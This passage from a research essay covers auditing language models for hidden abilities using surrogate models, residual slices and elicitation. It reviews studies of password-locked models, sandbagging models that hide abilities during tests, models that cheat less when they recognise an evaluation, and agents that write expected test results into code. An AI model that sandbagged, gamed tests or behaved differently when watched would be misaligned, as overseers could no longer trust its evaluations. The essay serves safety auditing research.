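and the auditor would need about 300,000 inputs to raise that to 95%. Even a surrogate that satisfies the regularity lemma can have any residual at all on a slice this rare.

Even if one triggered input happens to be among the 10,000, its gap of 5 nats adds only 0.0005 nats to the average. If the gaps on ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the standard error of the average is 0.002 nats, four times what the triggered input added, so the average would still look normal. Sorting the inputs by gap size works much better, because the triggered input would be at or near the top of the list.

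The auditor can do better by testing the kind of input in which the trigger is more common. If it appears in 1 of every 100 prompts about computer security, 300 such prompts give the same 95% chance of including it at least once as 300,000 random ones. But the auditor has to suspect computer security first, as with the Gemma model's assumption about gender.

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can also make rare behavior more common. Kocher and colleagues describe a method from 2025 that exaggerates the difference between the two versions' token scores while the model writes. If fine-tuning raised a token's score by 3, adding that difference two more times multiplies the token's odds by about 400. Too much exaggeration makes the text incoherent, and some changes may not show up without that much.

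### Abilities behind a password

A trigger can also be something no auditor would find by chance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ideas. A model *exhibits* a capability if it does a task well on representative inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. (A prompt asking the model to translate French words is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not, because the dictionary would supply the capability.) The capability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt.

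To study hidden abilities that they knew were present, researchers trained *password-locked models*, which do a task well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. For an auditor without the password, the weaker model is a close surrogate for the locked one, and the small gap between them contains little sign of the hidden ability.

The researchers then tried *elicitation*, which means prompting or training a model to show an ability it doesn't show by default. They fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without using the password. For programming and maths, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one branch of maths also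 unlocked the others, even when each branch had its own password.

One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement after seeing one suggests that the ability was already there. But the solutions have to be good. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked models outperformed it but often did far worse than they did with the password. This could be a serious problem when a hidden ability exceeds that of any person or trusted model available to write the solutions.

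If nobody can write good solutions but someone can recognise them, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round and trained on the 64 best attempts. If it solves 10% of problems, all 64 can be correct, but if it solves only 1%, about six are correct and the other 58 are wrong answers that teach it nothing useful. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a much weaker model and so rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

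Fine-tuning had locked these models, so more fine-tuning might easily undo the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small networks with the password lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, but it still worked. They caution that an ability hidden by accident could be harder to bring out than one that researchers had deliberately trained to be strong.

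### Two models with the same outputs

A password-locked model will show its ability when given the right prompt. Other abilities may not appear with any prompt but emerge after a short training run. This can happen after *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to lose an ability they consider dangerous.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. An auditor comparing the two would have found almost no behavioral residual. Next, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the first model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

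A third model, trained from random weights to match the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. So the first model relearned Korean quickly because of something left in its weights that matching the oracle's outputs had not removed. The researchers found the same pattern with an oracle that could add and subtract but had never learned to multiply or divide.

A network with only two weights shows how this is possible. Let it compute v·x and then multiply the result by u, so that its output is u·v·x. In model A, v = 10 and u = 0. In model B, v = 0.1 and u = 0. Both models output 0 for every input, and the residual between them is exactly zero. Now train each for one step to output 1 when x = 1. With a squared-error loss ½(uv − 1)² and a step size of 0.01, the update adds 0.01 × v to u and leaves v alone:

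| | v | u after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Model A gets the answer right immediately, while model B has hardly begun to learn, because model A already had the useful part and only the weight that passes it on had been set to zero. The intermediate value v·x is 100 times larger in model A, so someone who could see it would notice the difference without training either model.

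Developers don't have an oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the ability with three standard unlearning methods. They then distilled each suppressed model (the teacher) into a randomly initialized model with the same architecture (the student). The students behaved like their teachers but relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the relevant data. The results were weaker where unlearning had gone badly. In arithmetic, one method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method, and its students relearned the suppressed ability faster.

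This helps developers, because many of them distil their models anyway and can unlearn first. But an auditor who uses a student as a surrogate could miss a hidden ability, because the student can copy everything the teacher does and still lack an ability that the teacher could recover in a short training run. These were small models with simple abilities, but the two-weight example does not depend on size.

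Greenblatt and colleagues would not say that the teacher "possesses" Korean, since no reasonable prompt brings it out. Whether an auditor should care depends on who can train the model, which anyone can do if the developer publishes the weights.

### An audit of models that underperformed

*Sandbagging* is concealing an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, and both were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, although two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The auditors could also use a small model,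 Llama 3.1 8B, that they knew to be honest.

In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, while coin flips would get 2.5 right on average. They correctly suspected Oak, but they also suspected all three benign models. They wrote that Cedar, the other model that wasn't benign, was the only one they were confident should be deployed.

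Yew, one of the benign models, was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. It had no residual against the model the auditors were comparing it with. They still found it suspicious because its apparent size led them to expect better answers. Their suspicion came from comparing Yew with their own idea of what a large model can do, which was a poor surrogate for Yew.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned every model except Yew, each time on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar improved greatly on the tests where it had been sandbagging, so the auditors identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the benign models. But they ran out of time before they could train on a hacking challenge, and training on solutions to other kinds of task didn't improve Oak's performance,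 so they dropped their correct suspicion of it. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

After the game, the researchers tried the missing experiment and several other methods. The table combines results from both phases and the later analysis:

| Method | Cedar (many tests) | Oak (hacking only) | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
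| Trying different prompts | Little improvement | More improvement than the others | Often improved more than Cedar |
| Deception probes | High scores on many tests | No useful signal | Some false alarms |
| Training on one solution to the same task | Full recovery | Up by about 35 points | Sometimes up by 10 points or more |
| Training on a solution to another task | Usually large gains | Almost none | Some gains |
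| Training not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Training on one solution to the same task was the only method that worked on both sandbagging models. Training on solutions to other tasks did not work on Oak. This agrees with an earlier result from Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that training on a subject they hadn't locked did little to unlock the locked subjects.

Recovering an ability was easier than proving that a model had withheld it. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training was not hidden performance. One benign model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small honest model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. An auditor may not need to know where a gain comes from to judge how capable a model can become, but does need to know how much an honest model would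 gain before accusing it of sandbagging. Honest models differed too much for the small one to establish that amount.

Adding random noise to a model's weights gave a weaker version of the same result. The noise can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by about 9% of its original value on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and by about 4% on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent for judging an individual model.

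The game involved one team of auditors and ten models, including five easier ones from a practice round. In that round, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and accused none of the benign ones. The final round was deliberately hard, so one in five is not an estimate of how auditors would do with ordinary models. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that had to reason its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its written reasoning, or retraining might work less well on it than it did on these models.

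### When a model recognises the test

If a hidden ability rarely appears, an auditor can compensate by testing more inputs, but this won't help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test. A surrogate trained on test data will copy the test behavior and leave almost no residual, and the data won't show how the model acts in deployment. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to psychology, where people behave differently when they know they are in a study.

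Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

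A model can notice a test and still behave as usual, so the 96% doesn't show how often its behavior changed. Anthropic has come closer to measuring that. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the published results barely show whether those choices made the model look better or worse, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

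Two studies from November 2026 measured a change in behavior, with opposite results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so it didn't behave well on every test.

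In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar situations during real use. The models had to respond appropriately to things like warnings and restrictions in the middle of long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

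This may explain why one sentence had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since it revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. It also means an auditor can't correct test results by a fixed amount, because the error depends on the purpose each model infers for the test. Comparing the model and its surrogate on records of real use avoids the problem, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference directly. But an ability that matters in one conversation in 100,000 will be just as rare in those records as in any other random sample.

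Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record too. 凤凰网 reports on an AISI test in which models had to solve maths problems without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A surrogate that predicts a model's answers from its written steps would have no steps to use on such problems.

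### What activations and retraining can recover

Defenders of residuals can reply that most of these failures concern outputs, and that an auditor with access to the weights can also examine the model's internals. In the two-weight example, the intermediate value exposes model A although its output doesn't. Similarly, in the backdoor experiments of Petrowitsch and colleagues, a comparison of weights still ranked the planted word near the top after extra training had removed its trace from ordinary text.

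The evidence from activations is encouraging but uneven. Cedar scored higher on the deception probes when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it, even after the researchers controlled for whether its answers were right. The auditors saw the high scores during the game but didn't trust them enough to act. The probes failed on Oak. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that interpretability tools have also revealed an earlier version of Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behavior with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

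Little of this evidence comes from residuals, though. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues applied an SAE to Cedar and Oak and found that some of its most active features were related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But the most active feature in the original, honest Llama during the same tests was also about refusing a request. The researchers did not examine the SAE's reconstruction error, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hidden ability would appear there.

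Retraining has a better record. It brought back hidden abilities in the password-locked models of 2024 and in both sandbagging models of 2025, and it distinguished between Lee and colleagues' models when comparing their outputs could not. But researchers had planted or suppressed all these abilities and knew what they were, and none of the models tried to resist retraining. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with goals of its own might perform well during training and underperform again afterwards.

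The auditor also has to choose what to train on. Oak's hacking ability came back after training on one solution to a hacking challenge, but not after training on solutions to reasoning or programming problems. The auditors knew that hacking was on the list of tests. An ability that nobody has thought of wouldn't be on any list, so nobody would know to write a solution for it.

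## How would an auditor use residuals in practice?

To look for an ability that isn't on any list, an auditor needs another way to decide what to test. Combining methods that researchers have mostly used separately gives a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose several surrogates of increasing strength, such as a set of rules, distilled students of three sizes and an earlier version of the model, to see which gaps close as the surrogates improve.
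2. Estimate how much of the gap noise and size would cause anyway, by asking every question twice and following the trend across the students, and subtract it.
3. Group half of the prompts into slices, then measure each slice's remaining gap on the other half.
4. Write down a hypothesis for each slice that still stands out, and next to it the dullest explanation that would also fit. The two should predict different results on at least one new prompt.
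5. Test the hypothesis on new prompts, then by changing the model's activations, and then by elicitation.
6. Record what the audit did not cover, including types of prompt that were missing from the data and slices that were too small to give a clear result.

Computers can do most of the work up to the third step. After that the audit takes people's time, so their choice of slices matters a great deal.

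### How software finds slices

Sorting questions by subject, as in the calendar example, reveals only patterns in categories that someone thought to check. Automated slice discovery methods look for groups of inputs that nobody has labeled. Most of this research is about the mistakes of image classifiers, but an auditor could adapt the methods to disagreements between a model and a surrogate.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method that begins by converting each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. For photographs they use CLIP, a network that gives an image and a caption that fits it similar embeddings. The software then assumes that the images come from a fixed number of groups and finds the groups that maximise

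Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where P(j) is group j's share of the data, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its correct label, and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. With γ = 0, the groups depend only on what the images look like. As γ increases, the images in a group also tend to share a type of mistake, such as a prediction of "bird" for an empty sky. The software starts from a guess, calculates how likely each image is to belong to each group, updates the groups to match, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

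Finally, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. To search a residual this way, an auditor could replace the correct label yᵢ with the surrogate's answer, and each group would then share a type of disagreement between the model and the surrogate.

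Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case included a group, already known to the researchers, on which a classifier did badly. Domino found the group in only 36% of cases, though earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the classifier did badly.

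With trained classifiers, using the classifier's own activations instead of separate embeddings reduced precision on photographs by nearly 15 points. Kim and colleagues got a similar result when they searched for groups with systematic errors, so an auditor should probably use a separate model to represent the prompts.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compare several methods on four image collections with two known slices each. They match each known slice to the most similar group a method found and measure the share of that group's ten most typical members that belong to the slice. On ordinary networks, Domino's average share was between 0.44 and 0.75. Their own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00, but it works only on networks that first predict human-named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base their answers on them. Spotlight, a method that looks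 for dense regions of high error, never scored above 0.25. An auditor who goes straight to the regions with the largest residuals might do as badly.

CB-SLICE also ranks the slices it finds. A slice ranks higher if its members resemble one another and share the same wrong answer, and lower if it is very small. An auditor looking for a rare ability might want to drop the penalty for small slices. The ranking doesn't account for slices that arise by chance.

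Several recent methods use language models to describe the groups. Tjuatja and Neubig used one in 2025 to label groups of words in BehaviorBox, and Kempf and colleagues used one in 2026 to summarise groups of differences between answers. *HiBug2* (2025) describes images before grouping them. Models that handle both images and text tag each image with attributes, and software then looks for combinations of tags with many errors. The resulting groups are easy to describe, but there can be far too many of them. Thirty yes-or-no tags allow 32,480 combinations of three.

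Descriptions from an outside model can also be wrong. In an example from Konforti and colleagues, Domino's explanation for the errors in a slice of women's faces was "man". For text, a person can check the slices without reading everything. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments. In its most effective methods, a person labeled the comments whose membership in a slice was least certain. These methods achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

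### An invented audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor compares a chat model with its distilled students on 40,000 prompts. Software uses half of the prompts to define 200 non-overlapping slices, then sorts the other half into them, with 100 prompts in each. Noise accounts for disagreement on about 6% of prompts, and the trend across the students suggests that the largest one would disagree on another 9%. The auditor therefore expects about 15 disagreements per slice.

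Even if no slice had an unusual gap, about 10 of the 200 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. In this audit, 24 pass. Some of these gaps are probably real, but this test can't show which ones.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of slices, which gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025. A slice now needs at least 30 disagreements, and six have that many. This keeps the chance of even one false lead below 5%, which is stricter than necessary if a false lead costs only a few days' work. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the share of false leads instead. The auditor lists the slices from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last position k where

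p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k/200

The auditor keeps the slices up to that position. Here there are nine, each with at least 27 disagreements. Over many audits, on average no more than 5% of the slices kept this way would be false leads.

The auditor then repeats the comparison with an older, weaker model as the null model. Its students leave a similar gap in four of the nine slices, so the auditor examines those four last. They could still contain an ability that both models have.

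Of the remaining five slices, the one with the most disagreements, 63, consists of questions about prices. The model might have an ability with prices that the student lacks, or the two might only write amounts differently. They disagree on 62% of 200 new price questions, so the pattern is not due to chance. But when a script removes commas and decimal places before comparing the answers, the rate falls to 14%. The model writes "1,200.00" where the student writes "1200", and the original script counted these as different answers.

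Another slice, with 41 disagreements, consists of requests to edit unsigned writing. The model's suggestions, unlike the student's, mention subjects the writer has covered elsewhere. The auditor suspects that the model can recognise writers by their style, although it might have memorised these pieces. To find out, the auditor collects 400 unpublished passages and asks the model to choose the writer of each from four names. It gets 61% right, compared with 27% for the student and 25% for guessing.

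The auditor then copies activations from one writer's passage into the model while it processes another writer's passage. The model's answer changes to the first writer in 48% of cases, but in only 3% when the copied activations come from an unrelated text. After training on 50 solved examples, the model gets 80% right. The same training raises the older model's score only from 26% to 30%, so the examples alone don't teach the skill. The ability was real, and it was hidden because the evaluators had never tested whether the model could identify anonymous writers.

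| Stage of the invented audit | Slices |
|---|---|
| Found by software | 200 |
| Passed at the 5% level | 24 |
| Kept after correction | 9 |
| Gap much smaller for the older model | 5 |
| Confirmed ability | 1 |
| Habit of formatting or phrasing | 3 |
| Not determined | 1 |

The record should state how much the audit could have missed. A slice with a true disagreement rate of 40% would almost certainly have reached 27 disagreements, but one with a rate of 20% would have done so only about 6% of the time. The record should also list the four postponed slices and note that the audit could easily miss very rare abilities and ones the model hides on purpose.

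### Would other methods find more for the same effort?

An auditor could instead start with Petri, the agent that questioned Talaei and colleagues' models about owls and Fanta. One language model improvises conversations from a short written scenario, and another scores the transcripts. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, says in its *Inspect Petri* documentation that a full run has over 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, typically takes a few hours, and costs a "non-trivial" amount in model fees. That is probably less work than training several surrogates and investigating slices by hand, but the search starts from scenarios that people have thought of.

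Models may also recognise these scenarios as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios and a filter on the auditor's messages reduced signs of this recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real use. Their measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score. Comparing a model with a surrogate on records of real use avoids the problem.

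An auditor can also use Petri and residuals together. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends paying more attention to differences between runs than to the scores themselves. An auditor could therefore run Petri on both the model and the surrogate, then read the transcripts for the scenarios where their scores differ most.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviors and has been trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with a model, with or without an extra tool, and writes up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeds if any guess is right.

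These models deny their behaviors, so asking about them rarely works. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 models with known behaviors and used them to train a single add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. The add-on also works on other models fine-tuned from the same base model, so auditors don't have to repeat the extensive initial training for each audit.

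| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Many prompts with the start of an answer already written | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many texts to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter | 59% |

The last figure comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who reported 53% for the next-best tool. Since Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their best tool, the adapter may be only about one percentage point ahead.

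The *logit lens*, one of the less helpful tools on AuditBench, uses a kind of residual to select text. It turns the activation at a middle layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. The researchers kept only the positions where the KL divergence between this prediction and the model's final one was above a threshold, so the middle layer acted as a surrogate for the whole model. The tool helped little with any type of model. This result is only weak evidence against the six-step procedure, because the agent received predictions from 50 generic prompts and no slices.

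Sparse autoencoders also helped little overall, partly because the agents didn't know how to use the evidence. In a model that cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. An auditor who finds the right slice could fail in the same way when forming a hypothesis about it.

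Most of the AuditBench behaviors are tendencies, such as flattery, so these success rates don't show how often a tool would find a hidden ability. The two sandbagging models are a closer test. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about them and 15.8% of its answers about similar models that weren't sandbagging. So a single such answer only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The adapter also didn't identify which abilities the models were hiding.

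Introspection adapters can also produce confident but false reports. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested one adapter on seven hidden behaviors. Its success rate varied from nearly perfect to zero, and where it failed completely, more than 95% of its reports described behaviors the model didn't have. They also trained a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. These adapters detected all seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of false reports. But an outside auditor usually won't have that data, and the method looks only for what fine-tuning added.

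A surrogate can also make an auditing agent more effective. When the AuditBench agent questioned Talaei and colleagues' cartridge models instead of the suspect models, it found the preference for owls in 30% of sessions, up from 13%, and the preference for Fanta in 67%, up from 17%. Talaei and colleagues count the share of successful sessions because flagging a model whenever any one session finds something would be misleading. If each of 30 sessions had a 5% chance of reporting a preference that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false report would be 79%, which is the same problem as testing 200 slices.

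### How to test the whole proposal

Researchers could test whether slices with large residuals contain hidden abilities more often than other slices by planting abilities in a set of models and having auditors search for them without knowing what they are. Some should affect ordinary answers, and others should appear only after a password, so the test also measures what the method misses.

Some test models should have no planted ability, and some should have only a new formatting habit. Otherwise a method that always reports an ability would look better than it is. Raynal and colleagues propose a similar mixture for testing their procedure, including cases with nothing to find and cases where the evidence isn't enough to identify the cause and the right answer is "not determined".

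After subtracting the expected gap, the auditors would rank the slices by residual and investigate the top ten. Suppose four of 200 slices contain planted abilities. Ten slices chosen at random would include 0.2 of those four on average, with about a 19% chance of including at least one.

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. Surrogates tend to fail on difficult text, where a strong model's special abilities may also matter most. Ranking slices by difficulty, for example by how badly an unrelated language model predicts the text, might therefore find the same abilities without any surrogate. Other simple baselines could rank slices by prompt length, the model's own uncertainty, or a language model's ratings of which slices look worth testing. If the residual ranking found three of the four abilities and the difficulty ranking found two, the surrogates would have added only one. The researchers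 should also count the hours of work each method needs per confirmed ability.

Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Eyuboglu and colleagues had known slices to find, but their method looked for a classifier's errors, not its disagreements with a surrogate. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviors and compared tools against a common baseline, but did not use slices. Talaei and colleagues came closest. They planted preferences rather than abilities and showed that a surrogate made those preferences easier to detect, but they did not rank slices. None of the three compared ranking slices by residual with choosing them at random or by text difficulty.

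How researchers plant the abilities could also affect the result. On AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned the same behaviors from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A test of residuals would therefore need several ways of planting each ability.
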